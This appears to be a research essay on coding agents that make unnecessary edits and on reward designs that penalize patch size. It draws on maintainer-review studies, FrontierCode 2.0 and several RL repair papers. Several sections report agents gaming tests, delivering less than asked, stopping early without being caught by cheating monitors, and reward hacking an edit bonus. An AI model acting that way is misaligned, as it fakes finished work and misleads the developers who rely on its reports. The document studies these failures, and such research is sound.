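In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a direct comparison between tests and reviewers. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

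Maintainers also disagree about good code, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and the maintainers would merge 24 of its patches. The raw gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives about 35, which reduces the gap to about 25 points.

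The gap averaged 35 points before the correction and 24 after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest, where one maintainer reviewed all the patches.

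When METR counted every patch that passed the tests and that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still roughly half of their scores from the tests alone. METR used this looser standard to check whether the maintainers were mostly objecting to details, since they had rated the merged human patches as 90% of the way there on average.

Some conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. The models are also more than a year old, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time.

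### Which rejections concern restraint

METR's maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch, and none corresponds exactly to a lack of restraint. "Code quality" covers verbose code, but also poor style and departures from the project's standards. "Core functionality" means the patch has bugs or doesn't resolve the problem. "Breaks other code" means the patch changes unrelated code and breaks it, so some of these patches failed because the agent edited more than it needed to.

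The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors, so the 24-point gap does not measure excess code. Needless additions probably account for a modest part of the gap, but the three categories are too broad to show how much.

The reasons differed between models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. GPT-5 also made the largest unnecessary edits in the repair experiment by Zhu and colleagues, so over-editing may partly explain its lower quality, though METR's data can't confirm this.

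### Rejections in real projects

Maintainers rarely cite excess as their reason for rejecting an agent's work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sorted 600 rejected pull requests by hand. It placed 24 of them (4%) in a category for features maintainers said they didn't want, which includes excessive or unnecessary changes. Problems in the code accounted for 22%, and the largest group was pull requests that reviewers had abandoned.

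The 4% probably understates the effect of excessive size, because a maintainer put off by a long patch may never reply. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that larger changes in the same data were merged less often. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* examined 92 rejected pull requests and found that the most common reasons included the pull request's complexity and changes in the project since the agent started. Only 4.4% were rejected for technical reasons. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) compared a sample of agent and human pull requests, and every one that maintainers rejected for its size came from an agent.

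Size can also be a sign of another problem. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that the median number of lines changed in rejected fixes ranged from 81 to 293, depending on the reason for rejection. The median was highest for technical problems such as failed automatic checks, followed by fixes that maintainers rejected as irrelevant, which were ahead of those with a faulty implementation. A long patch has more places to fail and may be tackling a harder problem, so the lower merge rate for large changes doesn't show that shrinking them would get them accepted.

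### Reviewing twice as much code

We can learn less about a patch from a maintainer's decision when the maintainer has little time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the rest came from AI.

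The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. After the announcement, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. He and colleagues see this as evidence that developers weren't splitting their work to raise the count. They didn't measure how many of the extra lines were necessary.

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company made up most of the difference with automated review:

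| Share of pull requests with... | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer went on writing about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

None of this caused a visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures mainly detect code that breaks something. A redundant export button that works doesn't need to be removed urgently, so unnecessary features could build up without affecting either figure.

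After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author, but they didn't go through more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret the delay as reviewers engaging more rather than authors doing more rework.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors were responsible for it.

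### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to grade patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements it meets.

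Some of the requirements deal directly with restraint. A maintainer can list files that the patch must leave alone or delete, and can limit the number of changed lines, the number of files or the net growth of the code. A language model can also check that a change stays within a particular function.

Other requirements concern aspects of good design besides avoiding excess code. In one task, agents had to send every warning in a program through a new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output is the same today, but the lines would go to different places if someone later changed where the function sends warnings. The maintainer treated this as a blocker.

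Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, largely keeps this method but has larger tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. These were some of the scores at launch, with each model at its best reasoning level:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
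| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The scores understate how often a model clears every blocker, because a patch can clear them all and still lose points on lesser requirements. The scores also combine correctness, style and scope, so a model could rank well overall and still make larger changes than necessary.

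Version 2.0 also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should find and fix both. In FixedBench, by contrast, an agent failed the task if it fixed a related problem when the reported bug was already gone.

Both rules are reasonable for their own cases, but an agent trained on only one of these benchmarks would learn a habit that lowers its score on the other. FrontierCode handles this by having each project's maintainer decide how far a fix should extend.

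### Models as reviewers

By the end of the period He and colleagues studied, a pull request at the company was more likely to get a review from a model than from a person. If model reviewers share the tendency to add, their comments could make patches longer. Reviewing also favours additions, whether a model or a person does it, because a reviewer can show that a check is missing by naming one input that crashes the program. To show that a check is unnecessary, the reviewer has to establish that no such input can ever arrive.

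The indirect evidence is mixed. Some of Mittal and colleagues' model judges gave flexible or abstract code more credit than users did, which suggests they would ask for more of it. But in Goel and colleagues' self-audit, models dropped unrequested behaviour much more readily than code the tests required. A model reviewer's requests may depend largely on its instructions, since asking for open comments invites suggestions and asking for a justification of each change invites cuts.

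He et al. counted automated reviews but didn't classify what the reviews asked for, so their study can't settle this. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at the company. Pull requests grew over the same period, but the bots may not have caused that growth, because the share written by AI also rose. He et al. also note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

An unnecessary review comment does more harm when the author of the patch is also a model. Suppose a model reviewer recommends making the export button handle reports with no expenses, even though the page hides the button for those reports. A programmer who knows the page would point this out and move on. An agent may well add a check for empty reports, since agents tend to keep editing when asked. On the next pass, the reviewer could flag the new check for having no test.

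Researchers could measure this with patches that maintainers merged without requesting changes. Model reviewers would comment on the patches, an agent would revise them in response, and the researchers would compare necessity precision before and after. The test set should also include patches with unnecessary code deliberately added and patches with something missing, because a reviewer that never comments would do well on clean patches alone.

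Narrower questions might produce better reviews. In FrontierCode, a model judges code quality against a criterion a maintainer wrote for that task. Each task's author also writes four solutions meant to earn different scores, to check that the grading separates good patches from mediocre ones. A team could write similar criteria for its own reviewer, such as whether a patch adds a second way to do something the project already does.

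### Merge decisions as a training signal

Maintainers already decide which patches to merge, so a developer can train models on those decisions without paying for new ratings. Maintainers expect to deal with the code later, and their decisions reflect things that tests miss, including whether a patch follows the project's conventions and stays within its task.

METR's human patches give an idea of how noisy maintainers' decisions are. Suppose maintainers accept a good patch 68% of the time and a bloated one 40% of the time. A developer pairs good patches with bloated ones, has each patch reviewed separately, and keeps only the pairs in which one was accepted and the other rejected. The developer would keep about 54% of the pairs, and in nearly a quarter of those, the accepted patch would be the bloated one. With enough pairs, the preference for good patches would still be clear, because random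 errors tend to cancel out.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found an observable failure by the agent in only 126 (36%). Many of the rest were duplicates, tests of the tool, or work that another change had replaced, and for some there was no way to tell. The share with an observable failure was 24% for Devin and 48% for OpenAI's Codex, so rejection is a less reliable sign of failure for some agents than for others. If reviewers also ignore long patches more often than short ones, the errors would consistently favour short patches instead of cancelling out, and a model trained on every rejection would learn that length is bad even when the task needs it.

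Acceptances are also an unreliable sign of restraint. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers merged at least 85% of pull requests, and about half got a human approval without any comment. Reviewers would usually accept a useful patch that includes one unnecessary setting, and a model trained on acceptances would get the same reward for the setting as for the rest. Merged code is also an imperfect example to imitate. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, and Cognition reports that its audits often found edge cases that the merged versions didn't handle.

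Reviewers also decide whether to merge code before anyone has had to maintain it. He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 14 days, but a redundant export format might cause no trouble until someone adds a currency field a year later. A developer could wait and check which merged code programmers later deleted or had to work around, but by then the models that wrote it would be several generations old. Programmers also change some files often for good reasons, so frequent changes wouldn't prove that the original code was a mistake.

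Merge records leave out work that never becomes a pull request, which is their most serious omission for teaching restraint. The user may discard an agent's worst patches before any maintainer sees them, and if the agent points the user to an existing export menu and changes nothing, there is no merge decision to record. Merge records therefore contain few examples of an agent correctly declining a feature, and a model trained only on them would have little chance to learn when to decline. A developer would have to collect those examples separately, from conversations in which the user accepted the advice and didn't ask for the feature again.

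Detailed grading criteria avoid some of these problems but take a lot of work. FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total. Revisions made during review may be an easier source of training data. When a maintainer asks for an unneeded option to be removed and then merges the shorter patch, the versions before and after form a pair for the same task, with a stated reason for the change. If the maintainer instead asks for a missing case to be handled, the longer version is the better one. Training on both kinds of pair would give a model examples of when to cut and when to add, but it would leave out abandoned pull requests. It would also depend on people continuing to write review comments, which they did on only about a fifth of pull requests at He and colleagues' company by April 2026.

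## Rewards for small and simple changes

A model in reinforcement learning makes many thousands of attempts, and maintainers' verdicts are too slow and scarce to score them all, but a program can measure the size of every attempt immediately. A parsimony reward raises the model's score for correctness and lowers it for size, complexity or the extent of the edit. Such rewards, and some of their problems, are decades older than language models.

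### Parsimony pressure in genetic programming

Genetic programming keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each on how well it does a task (its fitness), and makes new candidates by altering and recombining the best. The programs tend to grow, and *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) describes this "bloat" as growth that continues even after fitness has stopped improving. Bloat makes programs harder to read. The paper also explains that allowing larger programs gives the search more ways to fit its examples, so it is more likely to settle on a program that fails on anything new.

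John Koza, a founder of the field, suggested a remedy called parsimony pressure. As *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) explains, it combines fitness and size in a single objective. If *f(x)* is the fitness of program *x* and *ℓ(x)* is its size, the adjusted fitness is

$$f_p(x) = f(x) - c\,\ell(x)$$

The parsimony coefficient *c* is the number of points a program loses for each unit of size. Suppose one program passes 90 of 100 test cases with 50 instructions, and another passes 80 with 10. The first wins 85 to 79 when *c* is 0.1, but loses 65 to 75 when *c* is 0.5. The right value of *c* also changes during a search. According to the survey, a constant coefficient only partly controls average size, while recalculating it as the search runs controls size tightly.

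Another version, lexicographic parsimony pressure, doesn't require choosing a penalty for size. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) analyses this method, which compares size only when two programs have equal fitness, so a smaller program never beats a fitter one. It can still hinder the search. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) constructs a problem in which a program must gain several pieces before its fitness improves. Each piece alone only makes the program bigger, so the tie-break works against the growth that the search needs.

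A coding agent that merges several exports into one may have to write the shared function before it can delete the copies. A reward based only on the finished patch doesn't penalize this temporary growth, but a penalty for size after every step would discourage the agent from starting the merge.

### What rewarding correctness alone does to edits

Most rewards for coding models do not penalize size. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and finds that compiling and testing the code is the main signal wherever the code can run. It recommends using qualities such as readability only as secondary signals, preferably on code that already works. The reward for the repair agent in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) is typical. It depends on whether every test passes, the share of failing tests that the patch fixes, and the share of passing tests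 that still pass.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how such a reward affects the size of edits. They trained two small Qwen coding models, with three and seven billion parameters, to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same repair several times, here eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Training then makes attempts with results above zero more likely and the others less likely.

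When the models were rewarded only for passing tests, they repaired more programs as training went on, but their edits also grew. Ke and colleagues measure edit cost as the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. Edit cost eventually rose above 0.6, equivalent to changing more than 12 lines of a 20-line program.

One test function should have rounded halves away from zero but rounded them towards zero. Swapping two operations would have fixed it, but the model trained only on correctness rewrote the whole function and introduced new errors.

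### PRepair's reward

Ke and colleagues' alternative, PRepair, needs a supply of nearly correct programs. The model makes these itself by planting bugs in working code. It writes 32 faulty versions of each program, and the researchers keep four that differ as much as possible. During training, each group of eight repairs gets its rewards in three steps:

1. **Accuracy threshold.** The size penalty applies only if the share of correct repairs in the group reaches a threshold α. With α at 0.8, at least seven of the eight must pass the tests.
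2. **Relative edit cost.** For each correct repair, the program subtracts the average edit cost of the group's correct repairs and divides by their standard deviation. A sigmoid function σ then turns the result into a penalty *P* between 0 and 1.
3. **Reward.** A correct repair earns 1 minus the penalty times a constant β. An incorrect one earns 0.

For a correct repair with edit cost *D* in a group that reaches the threshold, the reward is

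$$R = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{D - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{sd}(D)}\right)$$

Suppose seven of the eight repairs pass. Six of those change 10% of the lines, and one changes 80%. With β at 0.05, each small repair earns about 0.98, the large one 0.95 and the failed one 0. The failure lowers the average reward below 0.95, so training makes all seven working repairs more likely, including the large one.

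Suppose all eight pass, and again only one is large. The scores differ only slightly, but GRPO divides by their spread, which magnifies the gap. Training then discourages the large repair about as strongly as it discouraged the failure in the first group. β cancels out in such a group, so even a very small penalty has its full effect once the model reliably solves a problem.

These are the first-attempt results for the seven-billion-parameter model. A "precise" repair passes the tests and has an edit cost no higher than that of the known fix:

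| Training | Python: passed | Python: precise | Verilog: passed | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| None, but asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| RL on correctness alone | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| RL with PRepair's reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

When the model was trained on correctness alone, about one in eight of its working Verilog repairs was as small as the known fix. Adding the size penalty raised that share to 99%, and the model solved just as many problems. Both runs used the same data and number of training steps, so the penalty caused the difference.

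The smaller model benefited less. Its share of precise Verilog repairs was 34.1% before training, 18.6% after training on correctness alone, and only 37.4% with the penalty. Its Python solutions also became less varied with the penalty. Given ten attempts per problem, it solved 81.1%, compared with 86.5% before training and 88.4% after training on correctness alone.

Removing the accuracy threshold hardly changed the larger model's results, so the figures barely support Ke and colleagues' argument that the threshold is needed to stop the model from neglecting correctness. Without it, the model passed 90.7% of the Python problems and made precise repairs on 81.7%. Raising the penalty strength β from 0.05 to 0.25 had a larger effect, lowering the pass rate to 88.8% and precise repairs to 77.9%.

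The Verilog result may also overstate what the model would do elsewhere, because the test problems come from the same collection as the training problems and contain similar model-planted bugs. The Python test is more independent, since people planted its bugs. Ke and colleagues also tested each model on the language it hadn't trained on. With PRepair's reward, the pass rate held steady and precise repairs increased. After Python training on correctness alone, precise repairs in Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%, so the habit of rewriting also carried over.

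### A fixed price for excess

Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters and set the price of excess code in advance. A repair *M* that passes the tests earns

$$r(M) = 0.1 - E(M)$$

where *E* is the excess edit distance, the size of the edit beyond the smallest known repair. A repair that fails the tests earns −0.2. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores below a failed one.

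A modest addition can make a working fix score below a failure. The earlier example, a one-token fix to a 40-token function with a needless 20-token check, had an excess of 0.325. Its reward is 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225, which is lower than the reward for leaving the function broken. Longer functions allow larger additions. At 110 tokens, about the average in the researchers' main benchmark, a one-token fix can include up to 47 extra tokens without scoring below a failure. GPT-5's successful repairs in that benchmark had an average excess of 0.438, and a repair with that excess would score well below a failure.

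No user would rank a failed repair above a bulky one that works, as this reward does. The ranking does little damage during training as long as the model also finds small repairs that work, because those score highest. But on hard bugs, the only working repairs may be bulky, and training would then favour the failures.

### Imitation, preferences and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues trained the same model in four ways on 4,141 programs, each with one to ten planted faults:

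- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** showed the model the exact minimal repairs.
- **Filtered SFT** had the model write eight repairs for each program and trained it on the three smallest that worked.
- **DPO** used the same eight, and trained the model to prefer the smallest working repair to the largest.
- **RL** scored 16 attempts per program with the formula above.

They then tested the models on the fault types used in training and on 20 new ones, such as swapping "break" with "continue". To check general ability, they also ran LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which the original model scored 32.6%.

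| Training | Trained faults: passed | Trained faults: excess | New faults: passed | New faults: excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered SFT | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| RL | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

SFT looked almost perfect on the trained faults, but not on new ones. The model had probably learned to spot and reverse particular faults, which doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. Its excess on new faults was tiny, but that figure covers only the repairs that worked, so it doesn't show restraint. DPO kept its edits very small on the trained faults, but its excess more than quadrupled on new ones. With RL the excess hardly changed, and RL was the only method that didn't reduce the model's general coding ability.

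RL had twice as many attempts to learn from as filtered SFT and DPO. When Zhu and colleagues cut RL to eight attempts, it still repaired 76.3% of the new faults, with an excess of 0.030, so the extra attempts don't explain its advantage. When they repeated the comparison with a single fault in every program, DPO made the smallest edits of the methods that still worked reasonably well (0.013), but it repaired only 64.0% of the programs, compared with 75.3% for RL and 74.5% for the untrained model. DPO seems more likely to make edits smaller at the expense of correctness.

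#### Small adapters and other versions of the reward

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Zhu and colleagues repeated the RL training with adapters of different sizes, measured by rank. At rank 1, the excess on new faults was 0.166. At rank 64, it was 0.051, almost the same as after training the whole model. Its pass rate was slightly higher (79.7%), and there was no loss on LiveCodeBench.

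They conclude that minimal editing is more a stylistic preference than a new skill. That fits with how much a single clause in the request can do to keep edits small. It also limits what the training shows about taste, because a model can prefer small edits without judging whether a small edit is right for the case.

Changing the reward had a large effect:

| Reward | New faults: passed | Excess | Added complexity |
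|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

A reward that penalized complexity led to more complex code than one that ignored it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the complexity score is too coarse for such small repairs, since most of them shouldn't change the score.

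It is also surprising that the reward for edit size worked on its own. The paper attributes this to the dataset, in which a correct repair is always small. But the formula would give an even higher score for leaving the faulty function unchanged, so it isn't clear why the model kept repairing anything. I would be cautious about using such a reward elsewhere.

#### Real bugs in Java

Zhu and colleagues also tested the RL-trained models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, using only the bugs confined to one method. All the training had been on planted bugs in Python.

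| Model | Bugs repaired | Tokens changed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4 billion parameters, after | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14 billion parameters, after | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The preference for small edits carried over to another language and to mistakes that people had made. But the models repaired few bugs, so the figures for edit size come from a small set of bugs that were probably easy. The task was still bug repair, so the result is not evidence about merging duplicates or questioning a feature.

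### Under-delivery on real pull requests

A size penalty can also teach a model to leave work undone. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) took functions from real pull requests in Rust, a programming language, and had other models rewrite them, because they had found that models often make larger edits to code that a different model wrote. They then trained Olmo3 7B, a small open model, to make the change that the original pull request made.

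Their reward multiplies a test score by a size score. The test score gives 0.2 for code that builds, up to 0.4 for keeping the tests that already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing the new ones. The size score is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,D_m / D_h}$$

*D* is roughly the number of characters an edit changes times the number of lines it changes, with *m* marking the model's edit and *h* the developer's. A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's earns 0.75.

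A model that changes nothing gets a size score of nearly 1. If the untouched function still builds and passes its old tests, the model's test score and total reward are both 0.6. A fully correct edit earns less than this once it is about 42% larger than the developer's in both characters and lines. Doing nothing is therefore likely to earn more when the model is unsure of the change or tends to write long ones.

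The trained model made no edit in 19.9% of its outputs, although Zhong and colleagues had removed every task that needed none. They attribute this to the size score. They also found that the model sometimes skipped requested changes that looked minor, especially when it had to use a new name throughout a function. In one task, it should have replaced one error type with another but instead kept the old type and made an unrelated change.

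The training still helped overall. On functions by the other four models, the share of edits that passed every test rose, for example from 12.4% to 20.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5's functions. On Olmo3's own functions, the share fell from 24.1% to 20.3%. Average edit size fell by more than half, partly because the model left some functions untouched. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, which give a fairer comparison, its edits to the other models' code shrank by roughly a quarter to two fifths. Strict instructions in the prompt to change as little as possible didn't reliably reduce edit size.

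### Shorter programs for three-dimensional models

Rewards for simplicity have also worked in mechanical design. *GACO-CAD* (Wang, Zhang and Du, 2025) trained a model to take one picture of an object and write a Python program that builds the object in 3D. Engineers edit such programs later, so redundant steps slow them down.

The reward combines whether the program runs, how closely its shape overlaps with the correct one, and how long the program is. The length part depends on accuracy:

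- If the overlap is at least 0.8, a shorter program earns more than a longer one from the same group of attempts.
- If the overlap is 0.4 or less and the program has fewer than 110 tokens, it loses points for being short.
- In other cases, length makes no difference.

The second rule keeps the model from gaining by writing less on objects it finds difficult, since a very short program with the wrong shape has probably left something out. The researchers also phased in the length reward, raising its weight from 0 to 0.4 during training while lowering the weight on overlap from 0.8 to 0.5.

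By the end, a shorter program can be quite a bit less accurate and still earn the same reward. For example, a program with 90 tokens and an overlap of 0.82 would earn as much as one with 120 tokens and an overlap of 0.90. That difference in overlap could mean a missing hole or a misplaced edge.

In practice the model didn't make that trade. On one set of 8,046 test objects, programs averaged 93.1 tokens after training with the length reward, compared with 97.5 after the same training without it. The average overlap was 86.5% in both cases. With the length reward, programs were also about 6% shorter than before RL.

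The improvement is small, perhaps because the programs were already concise. The researchers didn't test whether engineers found the shorter ones easier to edit. A shorter program also didn't necessarily mean an object with fewer features, since the task was to reproduce a given shape and the model never had to decide whether a part needed a hole.

### Complexity, maintainability and rubrics

Edit size is a poor measure of a new program, so some developers reward general code quality instead. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) gives format a weight of 0.2, passing tests 0.3 and a quality score 0.5. Under these weights, a tidy program that fails every test can receive a reward of 0.7, while a working program with a quality score of 0.3 receives 0.65. The design seems wrong for both restraint and correctness because it rewards tidy code that does nothing useful.

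*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, describes one in which a model rewarded only for quality learned to produce empty code or comments. In another, effectively empty output got a perfect score on the Maintainability Index, a common measure of how easy code is to maintain. Kadam also compared several techniques on the same models. Fine-tuning for quality beat generating several programs and picking the best one, but only on the issue counts from its own checking tools, not on cognitive complexity or a model judge's ratings. Kadam recommends counting quality only when the tests pass, and evaluating the result with a different measure from the one used in training.

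Combining rewards can also make a model perform worse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models. A reward based on automatic checks that don't run the code often raised the share of programs that passed their tests. But one model scored 65.2% on a standard benchmark before this training, 59.1% after training with the reward for passing tests, and 47.6% after training with that reward plus one for correct formatting. Introducing rewards in stages recovered most of the loss, which gives some support for phasing in a length reward as *GACO-CAD* does. The study evaluated only correctness, so it doesn't show whether any of the rewards made code simpler.

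For repair, *BoostAPR* (2026) uses a penalty with a cap. It trains its reward models to predict the target

$$r^* = r_{\text{env}} - \gamma\,\min(\eta\,|\Delta|,\ r_{\max})$$

where *r*<sub>env</sub> depends on whether the patch applies and passes tests, |Δ| is the patch's size, and the other symbols are constants. If the largest possible penalty is smaller than the reward for passing, a bulky patch that works always beats one that fails. In return, a patch that has already reached the cap can grow further at no cost.

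For whole repositories, a rubric can describe restraint more precisely than a line count can. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a model writes a list of criteria for each reported problem. The criteria can name the function to change and a property the patch must preserve. For the expenses application, a rubric could require that the nightly export keep working or that the new button call the existing export code. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses rubrics to fine-tune software agents. However, if a model that tends to add things writes the criteria, it may list safeguards that nobody needs, and training would then reward them.

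Rewarding more edits, rather than fewer, also causes problems. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a bonus for suggesting several edits at once, which the developers hoped would produce more good multi-edit suggestions. Models trained with the bonus made slightly more edits (a median of 1.41, compared with 1.33), but the acceptance rate fell and fewer of the patches were valid. The developers considered this reward hacking, meaning that the models had earned the bonus without achieving its purpose.

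### How a small patch can still be a bad one

A model can reduce its size score by packing more into each line. For example, code that loads rows, filters them and returns the total takes three lines and 16 tokens if each step has its own line and a named result. The same code takes one line and 10 tokens if the steps are nested in one expression. Both versions are readable with three short steps, but a nested expression with eight steps is not.

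There are no reports of this kind of compression in the repair experiments, and in Zhu and colleagues' results the best reward also led to the least added complexity. But planted bugs that need a change of one or two tokens leave little to compress. A model that writes whole features under a size penalty would have much more opportunity to compress its code.

A more immediate worry is that the agent would learn to leave out safeguards. Goel and colleagues found that, of the code blocks that agents wrote and the tests didn't require, 36% made the program behave as the developer's version did. A reward based on those tests and on size would penalize the agent for each of these blocks. The agent would learn to omit a check for a damaged file, for example, unless a test included one. More thorough tests during training would help, and they matter more with a size penalty than without one, because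 the penalty teaches the agent to leave out code that no test requires.

#### Rewards that need a known answer

Zhu and colleagues' formula depends on the size of the smallest repair, which they know only because they planted the bug. A developer who doesn't know that size could still use a similar reward. RL compares the 16 attempts at a program with one another, and the size of the smallest repair is the same for all of them, so it cancels out if they all pass. Otherwise it only affects how a bulky repair compares with a failed one, and the developer could choose a threshold for that directly.

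Zhong and colleagues use the developer's edit, which can be taken from real projects, as the standard for comparison. However, developers' patches also contain unneeded code, and the code for a new feature can reasonably vary in size.

PRepair's reward needs no reference, but it can only compare the repairs the model tries. If all eight add the same unnecessary input check, none is penalized for it. Ke and colleagues' models already made many precise repairs before training, so training had good examples to reinforce. If an agent always built a settings page when someone asked for a button, training would have no simpler attempt to reinforce.

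Necessity precision could also serve as a reward that doesn't require a known answer. But it would require an extra test run for every block, and an agent could game it by writing everything as one continuous block.

#### Doing just enough to pass

Some agents under-deliver even without a penalty for size. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a pattern he saw while training and evaluating large agents. An agent would reason about which tests the evaluation was likely to run, write a couple of easy ones itself, and stop as soon as those passed. It didn't tamper with the tests or copy expected answers, so monitoring for cheating didn't catch it.

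A Google DeepMind study gives the example of an agent that writes its own tests. The agent first writes a test that checks only that an empty list produces an empty list. It then writes a function that returns an empty list for any input, and the function passes. A size penalty would make this strategy more attractive, because the function is about as short as a function can be.

Fu thinks agents stop early because training teaches them to satisfy the grader they imagine. He cites OpenAI's finding that, during one training run aimed purely at ability, the share of safety tests in which a model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. He describes early stopping from his experience as a practitioner and gives no measured rates. He says that forcing the agent to continue, or giving it better examples in supervised fine-tuning, helps a lot. A developer who adds a size penalty should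 at least score the work with tests that the agent can't see or predict, and check whether the agent investigates less than before.

### Rewards for deletion and refusal

All three repair rewards penalize larger edits, whether the edits add or delete code. Suppose a 100-token function contains an obsolete 40-token branch that should be deleted. Deleting it gives an edit distance of 0.4, while keeping it and adding an eight-token condition to bypass it gives 8/108, or about 0.07. If the tests pass either way, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives the deletion a reward of 0.1 and the bypass about 0.43. A model trained on such cases would learn to leave dead code in place, as agents already tend to do.

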